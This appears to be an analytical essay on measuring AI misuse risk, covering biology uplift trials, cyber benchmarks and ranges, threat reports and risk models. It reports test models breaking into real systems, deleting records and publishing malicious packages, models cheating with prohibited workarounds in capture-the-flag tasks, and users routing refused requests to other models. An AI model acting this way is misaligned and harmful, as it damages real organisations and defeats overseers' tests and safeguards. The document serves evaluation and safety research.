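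SecureBio disagrees. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Only learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

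Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn these skills, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms. This evidence is convincing for people with teachers, but less so for someone working alone and in secret, who has nobody to point out a mistake.

The trial gives some support to each side. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, because it depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the internet group managed it, more than the researchers had expected, so many beginners can evidently learn basic manual skills in eight weeks. But most participants failed at the later tasks, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable DNA design still did not succeed.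 Those 17 failures are the best evidence in the trial that practical difficulties remain after the design is right, although lack of time may explain some of them.

The low success rates on the later tasks are also hard to interpret, because a participant could fail for lack of time as well as lack of skill. Nobody could start on the virus before succeeding with the cells, and the RNA task became available only in the 23rd of the 39 sessions.

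Bad advice probably explains a good part of the null result on the DNA task, and the argument that text cannot teach laboratory work looks too strong. But nobody has yet shown that novices with better advice would finish the whole sequence.

### Help for novices and help for trained people

Another objection is that the trial studied the wrong people. Some commentators on biosecurity argue that models will help people with scientific training earlier and more than they help novices. A trained person knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so they may lack only one piece of knowledge. Historical cases are consistent with this argument. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher at an army laboratory.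 If the argument is right, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will miss the earlier period when trained people are the main risk.

The counterargument is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would want to kill on a huge scale, whatever their education. A population of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would contain an average of 0.2. For the biologists to account for as many successful attacks, each biologist who wanted to kill would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This is conceivable if, for example, a novice's chance were one in 10,000 and a biologist's were 15%. But the estimate depends almost entirely on the novice's chance, which is its least certain number.

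The comparison also leaves out everyone in between, such as people with a first degree in biology and a little practice. These people far outnumber those with PhDs and are much more capable than most of the participants in Active Site's trial, so they may well be the most important group to study.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, provides some evidence of what current models can offer trained users. Reilly and colleagues gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point of a decision and asked them what to do next. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

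A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. This supports the argument about trained people, because an experienced biologist could supply such a hint and a novice usually could not. The score is imperfect, however, because an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative to the laboratory's actual decision.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This is some evidence against large gains for trained people in laboratory work, though an average over ordinary research could hide a large gain for someone stuck on one problem.

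### A trial that could settle the dispute

The three positions lead to different predictions about newer models.

| Position | Novices with newer models | Trained people with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill is the main barrier | Better designs, but few more completed experiments | Some gain, where they lack knowledge and not skill |
| Bad advice was a large part of the problem | Many more completed experiments, especially in the DNA task | A gain, but smaller where they could already spot bad advice |
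| Models help trained people first | A gain that comes late | A large gain before novices show one |

Repeating Active Site's trial with a 2026 model would help, but a null result would again be open to both explanations. A better trial would add a group of novices who get an expert's correct written instructions but no model. If most of them still failed at the bench, hands-on skill would be the barrier. If they did well and the model group did not, the problem would be the models' advice or how the novices used it. If both groups did well, the reassuring reading of the 2025 trial would no longer apply to current models.

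Another group should use an older model, because a comparison with the internet alone cannot measure what a new model adds to an existing one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design outside biology. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

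Trained people vary widely in experience, so researchers could compare each person with themselves. Each person would do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Doing the first task might help people with the second, but the random order prevents this from favouring either condition on average.

The trial would also have to avoid Active Site's shortage of completions. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, with an 80% chance of success and the same one-sided standard of significance, would take about 250 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 40% to 60% at a single stage would take only about 75. This strongly supports the separate stages that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Researchers could give every participant correct materials at the start of each stage, so that an early mistake would not remove them from the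 rest of the trial. This would be somewhat less realistic, because nobody replaces failed materials in a real project, but researchers would learn at which stages people fail.

### Cost, delay and newer models

A laboratory trial need not cost more than a benchmark. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Benchmarks can be reused, but METR points out that they become much less useful for ruling out danger once models beat the experts, which now tends to happen within months.

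Time and staff are scarcer. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and METR thinks the main difficulty is finding people who can organise such a project well. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants gained access to two of them partway through. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the analysis of the transcripts followed in November. By then, OpenAI had reached the GPT-6 generation, and the trial's findings about o3 were of little use for a release decision.

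METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, alongside the quick tests that developers run on each model. The trials would show what benchmark scores mean in practice, and the benchmarks would cover models released between trials. This is sensible, but trials as small as Active Site's could not track gradual progress. If the effect on a typical task rose from 1.4 to 2, both values would be well inside the interval from the 2025 trial.

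METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good filters take months to build. Its proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial gives a worrying result. This is possible when the company serves the model from its own computers, but for a model with downloadable weights, such as Beam or Kimi K3, the trial would have to come before the release.

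## Cyberattack tests, real systems and reported misuse

A hacking test can resemble real misuse much more closely than a biology test can. Attackers work on computers, so evaluators can install the same software that companies use and have the model attack it. The test needs no laboratory and takes hours instead of months. It is also usually obvious whether an attack worked.

In hacking, a model can run the commands itself and the person may only have to choose a target, whereas in biology a person still has to carry out the model's advice by hand. A hacking score is therefore more direct evidence about harm than a biology score, though defences, safeguards and the number of attempts still matter.

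### From quiz questions to practice networks

The simplest tests are questions, such as those in the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which a model can answer without running a command. Among models from 2023 and 2024, scores on these questions correlated closely with general ability, so they add little to what a developer learns from MMLU.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used public set of capture-the-flag exercises. Cybench can therefore no longer measure improvement among the leading models.

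AISI has a harder set of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are effectively level, since AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level task.

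Even this set is running out of difficult tasks. AISI estimates that only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth after AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process. AISI normally keeps that limit because success rates without it are too high to compare models over time. The published figures therefore understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

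The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study used workarounds or prohibited actions in capture-the-flag tasks. A flag obtained this way is poor evidence of the skill the task was meant to measure. It may still be evidence of danger, because a real attacker doesn't have to follow the task's rules and would accept a workaround.

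Other tests use real programs with previously reported flaws. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100% to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. Some of the drop may come from memorised answers and some from harder flaws, but the two ExploitBench scores alone aren't enough to separate these effects. The newer version is much better for comparing models because it leaves room for improvement. But 39% isn't reassuring, because an attacker may need to exploit only one flaw in one program that the target uses.

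The most realistic tests are simulated networks, which evaluators call cyber ranges. AISI's first two were The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget grew by a given factor, with no sign of levelling off, so a result applies only to the budget used in the test.

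AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. That improvement could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

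Mythos Preview's earlier failure on Cooling Tower shows how a low score can mislead. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is almost no evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

| Test | Best result mentioned here | Room left to compare leading models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Every task completed | None | Joining many steps into one attack |
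| AISI's expert-level tasks | 71–73% | Some, as of spring 2026 | The same |
| ExploitBench, original version | 100% | None | Flaws nobody has reported |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | 39.0% | Plenty | Moving through a network after the first break-in |
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts | Little | Getting into the network, and active defenders |
| Zero Energy | Every completed attempt | None at the top, except in speed and cost | A security team that responds |

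### Zero Energy and the missing defenders

AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security than The Last Ones and that nobody planted a route through it, so the models had to find routes its builders had not intended.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is clear, but 12 successes don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

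Shorter tests had given much less warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives both models' results on tasks that each test one skill. On simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, and on finding and exploiting flaws they scored 100% and 85%. Small differences in success rate can matter a great deal in a long attack. If an attack had 30 steps and the model had to get each one right the first time, a 94% success rate per step would give it a 16% chance of completing the attack, and a 99% rate would give it a 74% chance. Real agents can go back and try again, so these aren't estimates for either model, but they illustrate how a large change in what a model can do may barely change its score on a test where scores are already near 100%.

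Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could try a hundred networks for about $5,000.

The result has three important limits. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and, according to Thesis9, a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team is probably the most serious limit. AISI's earlier ranges also didn't penalize models for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. In Irregular's tests, the one skill that hardly improved was avoiding detection, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. A model that is excellent at breaking in but mediocre at hiding would look better on an unwatched network than on a watched one.

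This makes it hard to decide whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI defines largely by attacks carried out without human help on "hardened" (well-protected) systems. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In its preliminary assessment, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. These statements are compatible because a few failed attacks on hardened targets don't establish that the model would always fail. The rating also depends partly on whether Zero Energy counts as hardened, which is a matter of definition.

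Safeguards also make these results differ from what the public can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could keep trying, but each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice and close the account.

### Uplift when the model does the work

Trials with people are central to the evidence on biology. The public evidence on hacking comes mostly from tests of models working alone and from observed crimes, so it is much less clear how much a model adds to what a particular kind of person could already do.

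A controlled trial would still be useful. Researchers could give novices a practice network and ordinary hacking software, give half of them an AI agent as well, and compare how many got in and how long they took. The control group would need the ordinary software because criminals already have it, so withholding it would exaggerate uplift. On an easy network, participants could hand the agent the whole task, so the trial would mostly measure the agent. A trial that used a defended network and included experienced hackers would be more informative, since their judgement about when to wait or change course might add something the agent lacks.

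A model's solo score is a better guide to uplift for cyberattacks than for biology. Novices in the biology trials often did worse than the models they were using, but someone who gives an agent a target and leaves it alone has fewer chances to make its results worse. A skilled user may even do better than the model's solo score, because they can help when the agent gets stuck, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower.

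### When tests reached real systems

During tests in 2026, several models broke into real organisations' computers, which nobody had intended. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed its first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth and assessed how the models had behaved.

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One model downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Anthropic judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings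 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Other organisations had similar cases. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems that summer.

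These were accidents, so they fall outside the definition of misuse risk, but they are unusually strong evidence of capability. They were unauthorised versions of what the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a close match to the harmful task. Nobody had designed the targets to be solvable, and the models found their own way in, whereas The Last Ones gives the attacker network access from the start.

The oldest case, from January 2026, is the most useful for interpreting scores. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. When AISI later tested Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the model completed only half the steps on average and never finished the attack. Failing to complete this range does not rule out that a model could harm a real organisation, because the range is harder than many real targets. Attackers can also look for the weakest target, while a test gives the model only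 one.

The incidents don't give a success rate, because most of the models in the roughly 141,000 transcripts Anthropic first searched, those in which a model might have had internet access, had no reason to attack anyone outside the exercise. According to Martin, the models in most of the summer's cases got in by basic means. The incidents therefore show that leading models can break into some poorly protected systems, but they are weak evidence about well-protected ones. The models also ran without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic found that its three main incidents would have been blocked by the filters on Claude Fable 5.

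### What criminals and spies did with Claude

Deliberate misuse is visible mainly to the companies whose models people misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical.

One set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login material from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, they used one stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

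A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a searchable website of stolen personal data to expose people linked to a political movement. In another case, a group that included two Chinese undergraduates searched continuously for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product.

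Anthropic's cases give some support to its strong claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's campaign would probably have needed several people a few years ago. But one of the students had worked at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. AI seems mostly to have helped the attackers work faster and do more.

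The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) reaches a similar view from the victims' side. It says AI is highly likely to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

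It is less clear whether the total number of attacks has risen. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the agency's later statement, because criminals switching from manual work to AI would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks even if the total stayed the same. Marginal risk depends on the total number of attacks and the damage they do.

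### Had benchmark scores pointed to this?

These cases were partly predictable from benchmark scores, which had shown models getting better at carrying out long attacks on their own. The criminals then used them that way. A developer who had followed the results on The Last Ones would not have been surprised that an agent could break in, gather credentials and continue for hours.

But much of the value to criminals came from work that these tests barely measure. The agents sorted enormous amounts of stolen data, kept track of dozens of victims and wrote software for selling what the attackers had taken. General models are very good at ordinary office and programming tasks like these. A general coding benchmark may predict this kind of help better than a capture-the-flag exercise.

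The scores were also a poor guide to which models people would misuse. All the cyber operations Anthropic describes used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which score higher. Fable and Mythos have stronger safeguards, and access to Mythos is restricted. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed, so attackers evidently want the strongest models. Anyone who calibrates scores against observed misuse, as NIST recommends, has to account for these safeguards and restrictions, because otherwise the strongest models would look the least dangerous.

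The best model an attacker can use may have open weights. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and AISI has since measured narrower gaps. If the gap stayed this small, defenders would have less than a year after a result like the one on Zero Energy before anyone could download a model with similar ability. AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

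### The five biology cases

Anthropic's threat report also includes five cases in biology, and the company says it knows of no other private company that has published such evidence. Anthropic does not name the institutions or countries. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm, so these are cases of possible misuse.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
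|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible or harder for the immune system to fight | Editing of research documents, and code that sent refused requests to other companies' models | Blocked the original grant application, but not the later editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning and data analysis, mostly clerical | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
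| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete grant application, in about an hour | Did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a program for improving them | Help in building both | Blocked little |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Research help, and progress reports that kept the substances' identities vague | Blocked little |

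The models' scientific contribution seems small in the bird flu case, where Anthropic estimates limited uplift because the models could not do expert-level research. Their contribution is harder to judge in the other cases. Claude Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis and experimental design for the third application, which is more than clerical help, but a grant application is far from a finished experiment. Nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved with another model or without one.

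These cases fit the argument that AI will help trained people before it helps novices. The users already had laboratories and colleagues, and they wanted help with planning, analysis and writing. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting failed experiments, which is a different need, and a trial with novices would provide even less information about these users.

The first two cases also complicate comparisons between models. When Claude refused, one platform's developer sent the requests to a competitor's more permissive model, and the bird flu researcher used weaker versions of Claude. Comparing the unrestricted scores of two companies' best models would miss this, because the help such users get depends on the strongest model that will answer them.

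Anthropic does not see the cases as evidence that a biological attack is imminent. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### How much threat reports can establish

A published case proves that somebody used a model in a certain way, but it is much harder to estimate the amount of misuse from a collection of cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, 67.3% of which used AI to write malware. That figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. If its filters detect malware more easily than, say, the sorting of stolen files, the share among all attackers would be lower.

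Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. A company that catches 20% of 100 operations one year and 40% of 100 the next will report twice as many, although only its detection has changed. A fall in reported cases could mean that attackers have given up, or that they have moved to models they run on their own computers, where no developer can see them. This gap is serious because a developer that argues its model adds little to existing open-weight models needs to know what people do with those models.

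Anthropic measures uplift in these cases by how far AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth. This is reasonable for an investigator, who can see that one person handled dozens of victims. Anthropic can say with confidence what Claude did, but it has no control group, so it can only estimate what would have happened without Claude. The same attacker might have bought tools from other criminals, hired help or chosen easier targets.

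A company's interests could also affect its reports, since it has reasons to emphasise cases that it stopped. Anthropic uses the biology cases to argue for giving the strongest models only to verified users. That argument may well be right, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic selected the cases. The NCSC's findings are valuable partly because they come from victims and incident responders, who can see attacks made with any model.

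Observation is least useful for rare disasters. If AI-assisted biological attacks with mass casualties had a 2% chance of happening each year, five years without one would be about 90% likely. If the chance were 0.1% a year, five years without one would be over 99% likely, so a quiet period does very little to distinguish a 2% risk from one 20 times smaller. Cybercrime, by contrast, happens constantly, so a large change in ordinary theft and extortion should appear in the records of police, insurers and security firms within months.

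## From scores to estimates of risk

Analysts cannot determine the likelihood of a rare disaster from incident records, and no test of a model measures it. To get a figure, they have to divide the harm into stages, estimate each from whatever evidence exists and multiply the results. Benchmark scores are evidence about some of the stages.

### The arithmetic of a harm with several steps

Suppose a harmful project has four steps that must all succeed. The first three each succeed half the time, and the last succeeds one time in 20. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

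0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00625, or about 0.6%.

Suppose a new model raises the chance of succeeding at the first step from 0.5 to 0.9. This would look like a dramatic improvement on a benchmark for that step. The whole project would now succeed 1.1% of the time, which is 1.8 times as often as before but only half a percentage point more. How much that half point matters depends on the harm. If the project would kill 100,000 people, it amounts to 500 additional expected deaths per attempt.

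The table shows how other changes affect the result, starting from ten attempts a year.

| What changes | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | 10 | 0.06 |
| First step rises to 0.9 | 1.1% | 10 | 0.11 |
| First step rises to 0.9, but the last is impossible | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Last step rises to 0.5 | 6.3% | 10 | 0.63 |
| Every step becomes 1.8 times as likely | 6.6% | 10 | 0.66 |
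| Ten times as many people try | 0.6% | 100 | 0.63 |

If one necessary step is impossible, help with the others adds no risk, which is a good argument for controlling dangerous materials. But if a model lets that step succeed even one time in 20, the total risk rises from zero to 0.6%. An uplift ratio can't express this increase because it would require dividing by zero.

If a model improves a step that already succeeds half the time, it can at most double the total risk, while improving a step that succeeds one time in 20 can multiply the risk by up to 20. A benchmark is therefore most useful for estimating risk when it covers the hardest step, which a test of scientific knowledge may not do.

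Help with every step compounds. Making each of the four steps 1.8 times as likely to succeed makes the whole project about ten times as likely to succeed, and a 20% improvement in each roughly doubles the project's chance of success. A small rise on each of four benchmarks therefore doesn't necessarily mean a small rise in risk. Ten times as many attempts would also raise the risk about tenfold, but benchmarks don't measure the number of attempts.

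Assuming that steps succeed independently can also understate risk. Suppose half of all groups can do all of the first three steps and the other half can do none of them. Each of these steps still succeeds half the time on average, but an attempt succeeds 2.5% of the time instead of 0.6%. Ability seemed to cluster like this among the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

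A real estimate needs numbers for each step, and most of them don't exist in any database. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for supplying them. The team comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In a companion study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of these is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The procedure has six steps:

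1. Analysts choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The lists they use for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic, common in past attacks and likely to change with AI.

2. They divide the scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each necessary stage, and the damage from a successful attack.

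3. They estimate every parameter for a world without useful AI. The records are poor. For the attempts a ten-person ransomware gang makes in a year, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400. The team settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500.

4. They choose benchmarks as indicators of what AI can do. From about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, the team picked Cybench and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. The team wanted tests that leading models had not saturated, that resembled real attacks and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty.

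5. Experts turn a score into uplift. For each parameter, the team names a benchmark task and asks what the parameter would be if that were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again.

6. A computer combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. Many repetitions produce a range of possible yearly losses.

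The risk estimates depend mainly on the fifth step. No data connect success on a particular Cybench task with the number of ransomware gangs, so the experts have to judge the connection themselves. This takes a lot of their time, because the ransomware scenario has ten parameters with five benchmark tasks each, which meant as many as 50 judgements per expert in each round. The team invited 43 people, and nine took part.

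Estimated losses with the best AI of October 2025 were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for phishing by amateurs increased the most. Estimated losses were higher still under the assumption that AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. A model has since solved every task in Cybench.

The size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' increase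 in total risk was much larger, in places more than ten times as large.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by leading state agencies and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that current tools would sometimes mislead attackers, which is possible. But part of the reduction comes from the way the method calculates averages. For a quantity with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, the mean is

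(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

Suppose the baseline estimate of the damage from an attack is most likely $5 million, with a range of $2 million to $20 million and a mean of $7 million. If a simulated expert also gives $5 million as the most likely value but a range of $3 million to $7 million, the mean falls by 29% to $5 million, even though the most likely value is the same. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

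The human experts made odd estimates too. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't adapt, and both assumptions push the figures up. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, because two ways of running the fifth step can give results that differ tenfold.

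### Drawing the line before the trial

Uplift trials could replace some of this guesswork, but researchers have to decide what result would count as dangerous. If they decide after seeing the data, they can always find a reason to call an increase small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from July 2026, has them set the thresholds in advance. The main threshold is a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, which is the standard for material uplift from Amazon's planning trial.

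This method also compares group averages, but it measures the gain in percentage points, whereas Anthropic's planning trial used a ratio. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 was well below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but its gain of 17 percentage points would have been large enough to meet Amazon's. A rise from 3% to 9% would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall short of Amazon's. For a weapon that almost nobody can build, that rise might be the more worrying of the two.

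Amazon's framework also sets a threshold for reliability. Experts estimated how likely each plan written or revised with the model was to succeed, and the researchers compared the average with how often real plots had succeeded. For nuclear weapons, they compared it with thefts and transfers of dangerous material that the authorities had not recovered.

| Field | Line for delivering the weapon or material | Experts' estimate | Line for mass casualties | Experts' estimate |
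|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 17% | 8% | – | – |

Only the radiological plans exceeded both lines, but those lines were very low, because attackers had used a weapon in just three of 42 known radiological plots. An estimate of 23% would have fallen below the biological line and far below the chemical one. The line is easy to exceed in a field where past attackers mostly failed. That makes sense for judging whether people with the model would do better than past attackers, but it is a strange way to rank dangers. The historical figures also come from real plots, while the experts were guessing from written plans.

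The reliability line doesn't use a control group either, so plans written without the model might exceed it too. It is informative only together with the main line, which measures the model's effect. The model exceeded both lines only in the radiological field.

Both lines depend on averages, so they could miss a rare success. One perfect plan among 45 worthless ones would raise the average by only about two points. To catch it, researchers would have to count how many people wrote a workable plan.

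### Weighting failures by how common a request is

Developers could also estimate how often a model's failures would occur in ordinary use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Such a score treats every kind of request as equally common. They propose a correction:

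calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

The shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar proportions of test requests for sexual content (80.6%) and test requests about violence or extremism (84.8%). But sexual requests made up 5.93% of real use and violent ones 0.79%, so the calibrated frequencies are 1.15% and 0.12%. A user would get an unsafe answer about sex nearly ten times as often as one about violence.

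This is useful for a company deciding which everyday failures to fix first, but it can give rare, severe harms far too low a priority. Suppose one request in ten million seeks serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, and the model answers 15% of them. The calibrated frequency is 0.0000015%, so a ranking by frequency would put this failure near the bottom regardless of how many people it could kill.

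The frequency is also nearly impossible to measure. If a sample of a million requests contained no such request, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 3,000 a day for a service that receives a billion requests a day. People planning an attack also don't behave like a random sample of users. They may rephrase a refused request many times, and more of them may come if word spreads that a model is helpful.

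Yu and colleagues recognise that frequency alone misses catastrophic harms, so they also multiply by severity. Their worked example is copyright, which has much better data than weapons. They consider a platform with 3.65 million queries a year and estimate that:

- about 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get around the model's safeguards
- 0.6% of those attempts succeed
- 0.2% of the successes lead to a lawsuit or payment
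- a typical award is $31,591

Rounded to powers of ten, the expected cost is about $10,000 a year.

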